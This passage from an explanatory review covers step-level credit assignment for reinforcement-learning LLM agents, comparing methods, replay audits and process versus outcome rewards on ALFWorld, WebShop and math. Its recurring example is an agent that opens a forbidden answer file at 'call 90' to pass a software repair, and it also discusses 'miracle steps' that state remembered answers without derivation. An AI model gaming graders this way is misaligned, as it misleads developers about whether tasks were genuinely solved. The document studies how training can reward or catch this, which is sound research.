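The true step advantage, A*, can't be observed, so Wang and colleagues estimate w from the returns, as the share of their variance that comes from the choice of action rather than from later events. At the fridge, that share is about 76% by a simple calculation, so the local comparison would keep most of its weight. In the flavour example, both attempts took the same action, so their different returns reflect later events. AdaStep changes the two advantages for that click to +1.07 and +0.35. Across three models and three benchmarks, AdaStep's largest gain over GiGPO was 9.36 percentage points.

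*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which adjusts the balance between A_E and A_S for every step:

A = (1 − λ)A_E + λA_S, with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

Here c measures how surprising the model's response was. It is the response's average negative log-probability per token, divided by the average over the attempt. A response of average surprise has λ = 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising as average gets all its credit from the local comparison. The reasoning is that an uncertain model has plausible alternatives, so the choice between them is more likely to matter.

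### Looking back from the result

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, don't need recurring states. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful outcome and measures how probable it now finds each action that the agent took. In theory, credit should depend on the ratio

ρ = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

where π is the policy's usual probability of action a in state s, and h is the probability given that the attempt ended this way. If the ratio is above 1, knowing about the success makes the action more likely, and HCAPO increases its credit.

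The ratio is hard to compute for free text, so HCAPO approximates it. The model scores each action with a prompt that includes the outcome. HCAPO divides this score by the average score over the attempt, clips the result and multiplies it by the discounted return. It then normalises the product and adds it to the GRPO advantage. The score measures how plausible the action is to the model given the outcome, which may differ from whether the action caused the success.

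Tan and colleagues also set negative hindsight signals to zero in successful attempts, a rule they call "do-no-harm". This protects useful steps that the model scores too low, but it also protects bad ones. Every step in a passing attempt keeps at least the advantage it would have under uniform credit, so call 90 in the software repair would still get +1.29 or more.

A grading program usually knows more than the pass or fail that it returns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use this information as follows:

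1. An adapter splits the program into separate checks, such as "the price is within the budget". Together, the checks must reproduce the original score on test attempts, including deliberately altered ones.
2. The adapter links each check to the actions that changed the relevant fact, revealed it, made it final or violated a rule about it.
3. In attempts with a positive advantage, a search finds a small set of checks whose failure would have lowered the score. In attempts with a negative advantage, it finds checks whose repair would have raised it.
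4. The linked actions share a correction, which VICT limits in size and adds to the GRPO advantage. If there is no reliable link, the advantage stays as it was.

If an attempt at the egg task fails because the agent puts the egg in the wrong place, picking up the egg can still get a positive correction, while the wrong placement gets a negative one. On ALFWorld, about 19% of actions received any correction. Each adapter took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work.

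Of the seven methods, only VICT explicitly accounts for forbidden actions. This helps only with rules the grader already checks, so VICT would have no check to link to call 90 in the software repair.

Li and colleagues also tested VICT on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers and has to follow company policy when it changes a database, for example by getting the customer's confirmation first. Agents trained with VICT passed 56.6% of retail tasks and 45.1% of airline tasks, compared with 51.3% and 40.0% for the strongest earlier method. Li and colleagues observed that the agents learned to ask for missing confirmations and avoid irrelevant database changes, but their main text gives no rate for either. The higher pass rates are weak evidence of fewer policy violations, because they could also come from agents completing more requests correctly.

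### Asking a model about each step

A judge can also supply information that the final result doesn't contain, which makes its scores process rewards.

In *TRIAGE*, a language model reads each step with up to five steps before and after it, without seeing the final result, and assigns one of four labels. Each label has a fixed value:

| Label | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Completes a necessary part of the task | +1 |
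| Useful exploration | Reveals relevant information | +0.5 |
| No progress | Harmless but changes nothing | −0.1 |
| Regression | Damages the state or repeats something without learning anything | −0.5 |

Training multiplies the value by 0.2 on ALFWorld and WebShop, adds it to the GRPO advantage and normalises the results over the batch. The correction is small, so before normalisation a regression in a passing attempt from the group of eight still gets 1.29 − 0.10 = +1.19. Over many attempts, however, the outcome part averages out for a step that doesn't affect the pass rate, while the penalty recurs every time. A regression gets 0.2 less than useful exploration each time, which offsets a difference in pass rate of about 10 percentage points (0.2 × 0.484).

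The answer file raised the pass rate by 40 points, so a regression label wouldn't outweigh its benefit. The judge would probably label reading the file as useful exploration instead, because the file contains the expected output and so reveals relevant information, as a failing test does in one of the paper's examples.

*TRIAGE* also derives when such labels help. Let δ be the true advantage of a step minus its uniform advantage, c the value of its label and λ the multiplier. Adding λc changes the mean squared error by

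λ²E[c²] − 2λCov(c, δ)

The error falls only if label values and δ are positively correlated and λ is small enough. If the judge is unreliable, there may be no positive λ that helps. The error is measured against the true advantage for the original reward, so a penalty on a forbidden step that helps the agent pass would count as an error.

Fan and colleagues use a *decision model*, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each step they ask whether it made progress toward completing the task, given the attempt so far. The record also includes the final result. They turn the probability p into credit with

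credit = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for that task. They then multiply the credit by a weight and add it to the advantage. This gives a signal about the task even when every attempt fails, as happened in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups in the first round of training.

### How much success rates rose

The table shows success rates in per cent under GRPO and under the new method. All the policy models are small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba.

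| Method | Model size | Training runs | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, rerun by Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 3, but 2 for GRPO on WebShop | 66.3 → 86.3 | 59.1 → 66.1 |
| GiGPO, rerun for *TRIAGE* | 7 billion | 10 | 79.6 → 87.8 | 70.1 → 74.3 |
| GACA | 1.5 billion | 1 | 72.8 → 96.9 | 56.8 → 81.0 |
| VICT | 7 billion | 3 | 77.6 → 93.7 | 66.1 → 83.6 |
| *TRIAGE* | 7 billion | 10 | 79.6 → 87.5 | 70.1 → 77.2 |
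| Decision model | 1.5 billion | 3, but 2 for GRPO on WebShop | 66.3 → 90.0 | 59.1 → 72.2 |

Tan and colleagues report that HCAPO improved results with a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Its advantage over GiGPO on ALFWorld nearly disappears with the smaller model, for which Li and colleagues list 87.0% for HCAPO (standard deviation 4.1) and 86.7% for GiGPO (standard deviation 1.7).

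The methods consistently outperform GRPO, and two independent groups reproduced GiGPO's gain over it. The sizes of the gains are less certain. The GRPO figures for HCAPO and VICT match those that GACA's paper quotes from Feng and colleagues, so several of these gains probably depend on one set of baseline runs. When Fan and colleagues trained the small model with GRPO themselves, it reached 66.3% on ALFWorld, not 72.8%.

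In GACA's own set-up, adaptive credit beat uniform credit on ALFWorld by 11 points. The uniform version, which sets λ to zero so that only the advantage of the whole attempt remains, reached 85.9%. GACA's gain over its borrowed GRPO baseline is 24 points, but the part beyond those 11 points probably comes from longer training and other differences. The standard deviation of 0.64 on the ALFWorld result covers three evaluations of one selected version of one trained model, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

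In *TRIAGE*, the judge makes each update take about 1.9 times as long as a GRPO update. Training GRPO for 300 updates instead of 150 raised its scores to 83.7% on ALFWorld and 73.4% on WebShop, closing about half of its gap to TRIAGE on each benchmark.

Fan and colleagues found another problem with WebShop: the standard training code shuffles the shopping goals so that 91% of the validation goals are also training goals for a given group. When they kept the test goals out of training, with one run per method, GRPO reached 69.2% and the decision-model version 77.0%, a gain of 7.8 points instead of 13.1.

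Some control experiments indicate that it matters which steps get the credit. When Li and colleagues shuffled the links between actions and checks but kept the number of credited actions the same, VICT fell from 93.7% to 79.4% on ALFWorld, close to GRPO. When GACA's surprise scores were shuffled within each attempt, GACA fell from 96.9% to 88.5%, below the best fixed mixture at 93.1%.

Bad step judgements can also be worse than none. The main judge in TRIAGE is an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. Without the reasoning, its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for finding regressions in successful attempts fell from 86 to 29 on a set with 35 such steps. Agents trained with this weaker judge reached 76.8% on ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop, both below plain GRPO.

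### What the agents did differently

Two agents can average the same number of steps and still behave differently because of how training assigned credit. In the ALFWorld evaluations by Fan and colleagues, agents trained with GiGPO and agents trained with GRPO plus the decision model both averaged 15.7 steps per attempt. The GiGPO agents spent 48% of their steps returning to places they had already visited and 24% going to new ones, while the decision-model agents spent 24% returning and 38% going to new places.

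In the rooms used in training, the GiGPO agents solved 63% of tasks within 10 steps, compared with 53% for the decision-model agents. Within the 50-step limit, the decision-model agents solved more, 90% compared with 86%. These differences fit the credit rules, since GiGPO's discounting favours quick success and the decision model is told to count a visit to an unsearched place as progress.

*TRIAGE* targets redundant and harmful steps within successful attempts. Its agents took 21.9 steps per completed task on ALFWorld, compared with 24.5 under GRPO, and 6.8 on WebShop, compared with 8.0. Removing the penalty for regressions lowered success on ALFWorld from 87.5% to 81.4%, while removing the bonus for exploration lowered it by only 1.7 points. This supports the claim that most of the gain comes from penalising regressions in successful attempts. These regressions include repeated clicks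 and wrong purchases, which the environment permits.

The agents' behaviour changed most clearly when Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule. The rule gave a step 0 if it had no effect, repeated an earlier step with the same result or wasn't a valid action, and 1 otherwise. It removed actions without effect faster than the decision model did. But looking around, checking the inventory and examining objects all produce some text, so these actions scored 1 without advancing the task, and the agents took them more often. Success on the validation tasks rose at first and then fell below that of plain GRPO.

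In the first round of training on one run, 38% of steps had no effect. By a rough calculation, if only those steps had scored 0, the average score would have been 0.62 and looking around would have earned a credit of about +0.79. The decision model instead gave looking-around actions an average score of 0.09, below its overall average of 0.15, so their credit was negative. These actions fell from 23% of all steps to 3%.

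After 60 rounds of training, the differences in success were large:

| Credit added to GRPO | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Simple rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Decision model | 72.1% | 82.9% |

Each row is a single training run, so the exact figures could change with another random seed. The 60-point gap between the rule and the decision model is unlikely to be chance, especially since the actions that became more frequent were the ones the rule rewarded by mistake. Smaller differences in the same experiment are much less reliable. For example, success in the familiar rooms was 72.1% with a weight of 1 on the decision model's credit and 77.1% with a weight of 0.3, but one run at each weight isn't enough to show that the lower weight is better.

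On WebShop, the decision model at first trained the agent to keep browsing and buy less, although an attempt can succeed only with a purchase. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so purchases had an average score of only 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searching, 0.47 for returning to the search page, and 0.20 over all steps. With the same baseline for all steps, searching got positive credit and buying got negative credit. In a pilot run, attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds of training.

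The low scores for wrong purchases were reasonable, but the credit covered only the step itself, so searching earned its score whether or not it led to a purchase. Subtracting another fixed number from every score wouldn't have changed this on average. Fan and colleagues instead compared each action with others of its kind, such as a wrong purchase with other purchases. The credits for each kind then added up to zero, so only the final result influenced whether the agent bought or browsed.

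They describe their method as general-purpose and write that "the last mile of agentic RL is now closed by decision models", but their evidence is much narrower, covering two text benchmarks with short attempts and one small policy model. The decision model is a closed commercial product whose training data they don't know. Each benchmark needed its own question, and they chose the baseline and the weight for WebShop using pilot runs. The main gains over GRPO on ALFWorld are still well supported, since they appeared in all three runs.

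The wording of the question also limits what the method can achieve. In ALFWorld, the question is whether a step made progress, and in WebShop, the decision model is told to treat the purchase as correct if the attempt succeeded. With a similar question for the software repair, opening the answer file at call 90 would probably get a high score whenever the attempt passed. Developers could use the same procedure to ask whether a step was allowed, but Fan and colleagues tested only questions about progress.

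## Replay audits of step scores

A rise in success rates doesn't show that a scoring method found the steps that mattered. A more direct check is to go back to a step, do something else there, and see how the attempt ends. This procedure, *executed replay*, has four parts:

1. Restore the environment to its state just before the step.
2. Repeat the agent's original action and let a fixed copy of the policy finish the attempt.
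3. Restore the same state, take an alternative action, and let the same copy finish again.
4. Repeat both branches many times and compare the pass rates.

To audit call 90, a developer would restore the files, running programs and transcript to their state after call 89. The developer would then run the task to the end repeatedly, both with the original action, opening the answer file, and with an alternative, searching the code. The original action has to be rerun too because the recorded pass was only one of its possible outcomes. If 80% of the runs pass after opening the answer file and 40% pass after searching the code, the step's credit is the difference, +0.40.

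The credit depends on what the developer compares the step with. If the alternative is deleting the program, after which the attempt never passes, the credit for opening the file rises to +0.80. Compared with the policy's usual mix of choices, it is +0.36, the exact advantage calculated earlier. The credit also depends on which policy finishes the attempt, since a weaker one might not be able to use the expected output. Zhang's survey therefore defines credit relative to a stated alternative, a continuing policy, a time horizon, a grader and a rule for handling randomness, so changing any of these changes the quantity being measured.

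### Restored states and text logs

The survey gives two propositions about when this effect can be learned. The first applies when both actions are possible in the same restored state and are run from it. If the two branches also have the same policy, horizon, grader and treatment of randomness, the average difference in their results is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the noise, but it doesn't change what the average estimates.

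Feeding the transcript back to the model doesn't fully restore a state, because it doesn't bring back files on disk, background processes or a login session. The model's computation can also differ slightly when it processes the text again, and the survey cites evidence that this adds noise to credit estimates for single tokens. The survey recommends running nominally identical branches several times to measure how much they differ by chance.

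The second proposition is the hidden-factor result mentioned earlier: text logs alone can leave even the sign of the effect undetermined. A build server can illustrate it. Suppose the server's cache is out of date in half of all attempts. The logs come from engineers who can see the cache's status on a panel, clear it when it is out of date, and otherwise leave it alone. The logs don't include the panel, and every attempt passes. Two different worlds would produce exactly these logs:

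| Cache | What the log shows | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | Engineer clears it and passes | Leaving it would have failed | Leaving it would also have passed |
| Up to date | Engineer leaves it and passes | Clearing it would also have passed | Clearing it would have failed |
| Average effect of clearing | | +½ | −½ |

In the first world, clearing the cache turns a failure into a pass half the time and is harmless otherwise. In the second, it is useless half the time and ruins the attempt otherwise. More logs wouldn't help, because they would look the same in both worlds. Replay would quickly show which world is the real one. An auditor could restore a server with an outdated cache, continue the attempt without clearing it, and see whether the attempt fails.

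A policy's own complete logs don't have this exact problem, but human demonstrations and shortened logs may. In the survey, scores from judges and trained critics count as proxies for the causal effect until someone has checked them against replays or continued attempts.

### How well replay reproduces itself

Replay has its own measurement error, so it needs checking before anyone uses it to check other scores. Haiyue Zhang, who is not the survey's author, checked it in *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), using ALFWorld and a fixed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The audit covers four steps from each of 43 recorded attempts, or 172 steps in all. At each step, Zhang ran 16 continuations for the original action and for each of four alternatives, then repeated all the runs with new random seeds. The two sets, or banks, contain 43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

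A step's credit is the pass rate after the original action minus the average pass rate after the four alternatives. Zhang compared the credits from the two banks using Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two banks rank the steps. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association.

| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson | Spearman | Average absolute difference |
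|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

With more continuations, the credits in the two banks agreed much better in value but barely better in order. At 16 continuations, the Pearson correlation was 0.406 higher than the Spearman correlation (95% interval 0.202 to 0.601), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably arose because a few steps had large effects and most had very small ones. The large effects appear in both banks and produce a high Pearson correlation. The order of the rest is mostly noise, which lowers the Spearman correlation because it weights all ranks equally. Only 3 of the 172 credits in the second bank had intervals that excluded zero.

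Small effects are hard to measure by replay. With 16 continuations for each of five actions, the 40-point effect of the answer file has a standard error of about 12 points, so replay would normally detect it. A 4-point effect has a standard error of about 14 points. Reducing that standard error to 2 points would take roughly 770 continuations per action, or more than 3,800 for one step of one attempt.

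Replay did better at ordering steps within a single attempt. Of the 150 pairs of steps that were not tied in either bank, 103 had the same step with the higher credit in both banks. The median Spearman correlation within an attempt was 0.600, but Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 attempts, because in the others all four steps had equal credit in at least one bank.

### Judge and hindsight scores against replay

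Zhang then tested two step scores against replay. One is a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO, based on the probability the model assigns to an action when given the outcome. The other comes from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that rates each step as −1, 0 or 1.

The judge's scores had a median within-attempt Spearman correlation of 0.114 with replay (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168), which is weak but unlikely to be chance. The hindsight score's median correlation was 0.019 (−0.109 to 0.081), indistinguishable from zero. When Zhang subtracted the correlation produced by randomly shuffling the same scores, neither score had a detectable advantage over the shuffle.

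These figures may understate how good the scores are because they come from an older, noisy set of replays. That set has only three continuations per action, and its pooled Spearman correlation with the newer 16-continuation bank is just 0.063, so even an excellent score could look poor against it. The judge's median against the newer bank was 0.775, but this result is inconclusive because only 13 attempts allowed the calculation and the interval runs from 0 to 0.775. The older replays gave the same median at the same steps of those 13 attempts, so the extra continuations don't explain why 0.775 is so much higher than 0.114.

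### Where to intervene in a failed attempt

A developer may not need a full ranking of steps if a score can identify one good step to change in a failed attempt. Zhang tested this on 30 failures, using a score to choose one of the four steps. Zhang then selected the alternative that had passed most often at that step in the first bank and measured its performance in the second. The best of four noisy results is usually partly lucky, so measuring it on the same data would overstate its performance.

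At the steps with the lowest hindsight credit, the chosen alternative passed 8.54 percentage points more often than Zhang's rerun of the original action (adjusted interval 0.6 to 20.6). This supports the claim that changing the action at those steps helped. It doesn't show that the score is useful for choosing which steps to change, since trying four alternatives and keeping the best one might help at almost any step.

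Zhang tested whether the score picks better steps than chance by applying the same procedure at a randomly chosen step. The alternatives at the scored steps passed 3.33 points more often than those at the random steps, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. This result is consistent with either a useful advantage or no advantage.

The two results are consistent. The best alternative gained 3.1 points over the original action at random steps, and its gain at scored steps was 5.4 points larger. However, 2.1 of those 5.4 points arose because the original action did worse at scored steps, which doesn't make the attempt any more likely to pass in the end.

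A score based on the model's own confidence, with no knowledge of the outcome, gave the same 8.54 and 3.33 points. It picked the same step as the hindsight score in 23 of the 30 failures, so the matching gains aren't independent confirmation, but they suggest that hindsight added little here. In a short training test with a smaller model, Zhang compared hindsight scoring with a version that withheld the outcome. Both started at 77 successes out of 128 tasks and had 70 and 72 after six updates. Only 7 of the 96 groups in the hindsight run contained both passes and failures, so the test had little chance of finding an effect.

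Randomly chosen steps have also been hard to beat in training. In *GraphOPD*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate a teacher model at only a few steps of each ALFWorld attempt. Training on random steps gave success rates 1.5 to 3.2 points higher than training on the steps where student and teacher disagreed most. Their own method scores each step by which later actions used its result, and they report that replay supports this score far above chance. Such a claim also needs a comparison with random selection, because Zhang's results show that a score can be associated with replayed effects and still not choose better steps than a random draw.

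### Step scores checked without replay

Replay takes a lot of compute, so some researchers compare step scores with a model's judgment instead. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the agent diagnose its own errors after each attempt. The agent names the type of error and the step where it occurred, and quotes that step exactly. Training discards diagnoses whose quotes don't match the record. A regression of outcomes on error types estimates how much each type of error worsens outcomes, and training penalises the steps in proportion.

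To test whether the penalties fell on the right steps, the researchers asked a separate language model to mark the decisive error in each failed ALFWorld attempt without seeing the penalties. They then calculated the *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages a score for each attempt: 1 if the marked step had the largest penalty, ½ if it had the second largest, and so on. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ordering 0.266. FAULT agrees with the judge much more than GiGPO does, but the judge did not rerun any attempts to check its choices. FAULT's agent also first learned to diagnose errors from another language model, so some of the agreement may come from similar criteria for what counts as an error.

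FAULT can also leave forbidden steps unpenalized, because it sets the penalty for an error type to zero if that error is associated with success more often than with failure. Even if "opened the answer file" were a listed error, the agent would receive no penalty for it as long as attempts that opened the file passed more often.

A model's score for a step can also depend heavily on how the model is prompted. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured how much each of 1,100 recorded steps from 100 question-answering tasks based on medical literature raised or lowered the odds an evaluator assigned to the correct answer. One version showed the evaluator the state of the task directly, and the other added a model-written text about that state. The two versions disagreed about whether a step helped or harmed in 48.3% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. Repeating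 the same version changed the sign in only 0.3%, so random variation in the evaluator can't explain the disagreement.

The added text seems to have said an answer was supported before the agent had retrieved any evidence. The evaluator was already confident, and the retrieval step appeared to add nothing or do harm. When Zhang and Li told the model to write only what the sources supported, retrievals that found evidence had a positive average value again. They rescored recorded steps and didn't rerun any actions, so they can't tell which version was closer to a step's real effect. But a developer who used such scores as process rewards could reinforce or discourage a step by changing the evaluator's input.

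### Training on a few replays

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) use replay as part of training. To answer a question, their agent searches for passages, reads them, verifies claims and gives a final answer. It gets a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and the list of supporting evidence is complete.

Replaying every step would cost too much, so their method, PCCC-RL, predicts the credit of every step and replays a random selection to correct the predictions:

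credit = d + (S / q) × (D − d)

Here d is the predicted credit, q is the probability of replaying the step, and S is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 otherwise. D is the result after the original action minus the result after the alternative, so with pass-or-fail results it is −1, 0 or 1. Dividing by q weights each replayed step so that it also represents similar steps that weren't replayed.

Suppose the method predicts 0.1 for call 90, the true credit is 0.40, and the chance of a replay is 25%. Without a replay, the step gets 0.1. With one, it gets:

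- +3.7 if only the original action passes, which happens 48% of the time.
- −0.3 if both branches pass or both fail, 44% of the time.
- −4.3 if only the alternative passes, 8% of the time.

Replayed steps average 1.3, so the overall average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.40, the true credit, even though the prediction was wrong. But this method adds noise. The standard deviation in this example is 1.37, and a perfect prediction would reduce it only to 1.26, because most of the noise comes from the replays. In their training data, Meng and colleagues found that 1% of the decisions accounted for about 26% of the total weight in the update.

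The method must choose the alternative without seeing the agent's action. Suppose a good search leads to a pass 80% of the time and a poor one 40%. If the program proposing alternatives saw the action, it might compare the good search with an option that passes 90% of the time and the poor search with one that never passes. The credits would then be −0.10 and +0.40, and training would reinforce the poor search. If both searches are compared with the same alternatives, with an average pass rate of 50%, the credits are +0.30 and −0.10. The policy-gradient derivation sets the same condition, that a baseline must not depend on the choice it is used to judge. Breaking this condition lowered the score on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several linked facts, by 1.5 points.

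PCCC-RL gave a correct answer with complete evidence on 56.71% of questions in HotpotQA, a similar benchmark, and on 36.82% in MuSiQue. It beat a baseline that had the same access to replays but lacked the correction by 4.19 and 3.86 points, and it was ahead on both benchmarks in all eight pairs of training runs. It beat C3, another method that trains on replayed alternatives, by only 0.89 points on each benchmark. After a single update from the same model and records, PCCC-RL and an uncorrected version differed by 0.12 and 0.36 points, neither distinguishable from zero, so the benefit seems to need many updates. Replay also roughly doubled the computation for the same number of ordinary attempts.

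The agents' behaviour changed along with their scores. On HotpotQA, correct answers with missing evidence fell from 11.05% of all attempts under the baseline to 7.76%, and exact repeats of earlier actions fell from 8.09% of actions to 5.98%. Correct answers that cited the wrong evidence rose slightly, from 3.54% to 4.32%.

Meng and colleagues handle unwanted actions with separate penalties. One covers claims that the evidence doesn't support, and the other covers attempts to access data reserved for the grader, which is close to opening the answer file at call 90. They trained agents on MuSiQue with and without replay credit and with and without these penalties:

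| Replay credit | Penalties | Correct with complete evidence | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30.14% | 17.30% |
| Yes | No | 36.15% | 14.05% |
| No | Yes | 31.03% | 9.59% |
| Yes | Yes | 36.82% | 6.28% |

Replay credit produced most of the improvement in answers. On its own, it also lowered unsupported claims by about 3 points, probably because the final reward already required complete evidence. The penalties produced most of the total reduction in unsupported claims.

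### Influence and permission

An honest diagnosis gets the same replay credit as opening the answer file if both raise the pass rate from 40% to 80%, because replay records only how the attempts end. Choosing different alternatives doesn't fix this. If every alternative were another way of reading the same file, the credit for call 90 would be close to zero, but the command would still be forbidden.

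If the agent pastes the expected output into the program, a stricter grader would help, because replay with additional tests would give the step low or negative credit. The credit stays positive under any test of the program's behaviour if the file leads to a proper repair.

Replaying a forbidden action also carries it out again, at least 16 times in an audit like Zhang's. That is harmless in a simulated kitchen but not if the action sends a message or changes a live database. Meng and colleagues note that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a reliable simulation.

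Developers could instead use replay to count violations. If the agent opens the answer file in 10% of continuations after listing a certain folder and in 2% after doing something else, listing the folder raises the violation rate by 8 percentage points. Such comparisons would help developers find harmless-looking steps that lead to a violation, but someone first has to define the violation and build a check that detects it.

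## Training experiments that grade reasoning steps

Replay can count violations only after someone has defined them and built a check. In mathematics, faulty steps are already defined and can be checked. When a model reaches the right number through a wrong argument, a competent reader can point to the line where the argument fails. Researchers can train one model on final answers and another on graded steps, then compare how many faulty lines remain in solutions with correct final answers. Such a faulty line resembles call 90 in the software repair, except that it is incorrect rather than forbidden.

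### Early comparisons on mathematics problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) made this comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It reported wrong final answers separately from *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one faulty step. Human annotators judged trace error on 200 problems per model.

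In answer-only training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those with the right answer, for up to five rounds. The simplest process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. Some versions added a trained grader, which chose among 96 solutions at test time and in some cases guided further training.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
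|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then answer-only | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answer-only | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

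The first two rows have almost the same rate of wrong answers, but answer-only training has nearly twice the share of faulty steps. The annotations are noisy. The 19.8% for answer-only training ranges from 7.9% if both annotators must object to 31.7% if one objection is enough, and the 11.4% in the other row ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. Answer-only training has the higher share under both rules.

These two models also had different starting points, since the answer-only model had never trained on human solutions. The third row is a cleaner test of answer-only training. Wrong answers fell by about two points, and the small rise in trace error wasn't statistically significant. One faulty solution shows why such training might fail to remove bad steps. The model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct 12. The sentence is nonsense but has no effect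 on the answer, so it is a neutral step.

The outcome grader learned only to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%. Recognising a wrong step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer. Trace error in the model without human solutions fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when Uesato and colleagues selected training solutions with such a grader instead of checking answers directly.

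*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect to train a judge. The judge earns rewards for predicting whether a solution is right, and its checking of individual steps improves as a by-product. The method relies on the validity of the steps determining whether the solution is right. In the software repair, a grader trained on passes and failures could just as easily learn that opening the answer file predicts a pass.

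*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used far more step labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The grader learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and these probabilities were multiplied to score the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring solution to each problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for majority voting.

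In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from rejecting lucky answers or from locating the mistake. They trained graders on identical solutions with different labels. Labels from checking the final answer worked worst. Whole-solution labels from the large step grader, which can reject lucky answers, worked better, and step labels from the same grader worked best, which suggests that both factors helped. They deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show that step labels make better graders but don't show whether those labels change what a policy learns.

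### Whether answer-only rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers also makes reasoning more correct. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. The mean reward is pα + (1 − p)β. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are:

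- Sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- Flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is larger than β, training favours sound reasoning, even if no one reads the reasoning. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the average advantage is +0.84 for solutions with sound reasoning and −0.36 for those without. This is the earlier policy-gradient result applied to whole solutions.

However, β is an average over all flawed solutions, and some of them may pass as often as sound ones. The same numbers could come from this mixture:

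| Kind of solution | Share of solutions | Right answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | +0.84 |
| Flawed, but jumps to a remembered answer | 20% | 90% | +0.84 |
| Flawed in other ways | 50% | 6% | −0.84 |

Even though the assumption holds, GRPO rewards jumping to a remembered answer as much as sound reasoning. If training removed only the last kind and left the other two in the same proportion, right answers would rise from 48% to 90%, but the share of them with sound reasoning would rise only from 56% to 60%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

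To test their argument, they introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K solutions has both a right answer and sound reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution's reasoning several times, with manual checks on some difficult problems. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training that rewarded only correct final answers. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model scored higher at every K up to 1,024. The gain was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no gain on another that includes many physics problems.

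CoT-Pass@K also rises when a model simply gets more answers right, so their other measure, the share of right answers that have sound reasoning, is more informative here. In their own training run, this share rose from the first updates onward. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most easy training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, right answers also increased faster than sound reasoning. This is roughly the pattern in the mixture above. Answer-only training improved the reasoning on average but left many of the flaws that didn't lead to wrong answers.

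### Jumps to the right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on final answers and sorted its flawed solutions that had correct answers into six kinds. In one kind, the *miracle step*, the solution goes through failed attempts and then states the correct result without deriving it.

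To find out where the results came from, the researchers had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws. This suggests that the model often remembered the answer from its earlier training, though Mang and colleagues call the link correlational. If it did, a miracle step is the closest mathematical counterpart to call 90, because the model gets the answer from somewhere other than the work, and this helps it pass.

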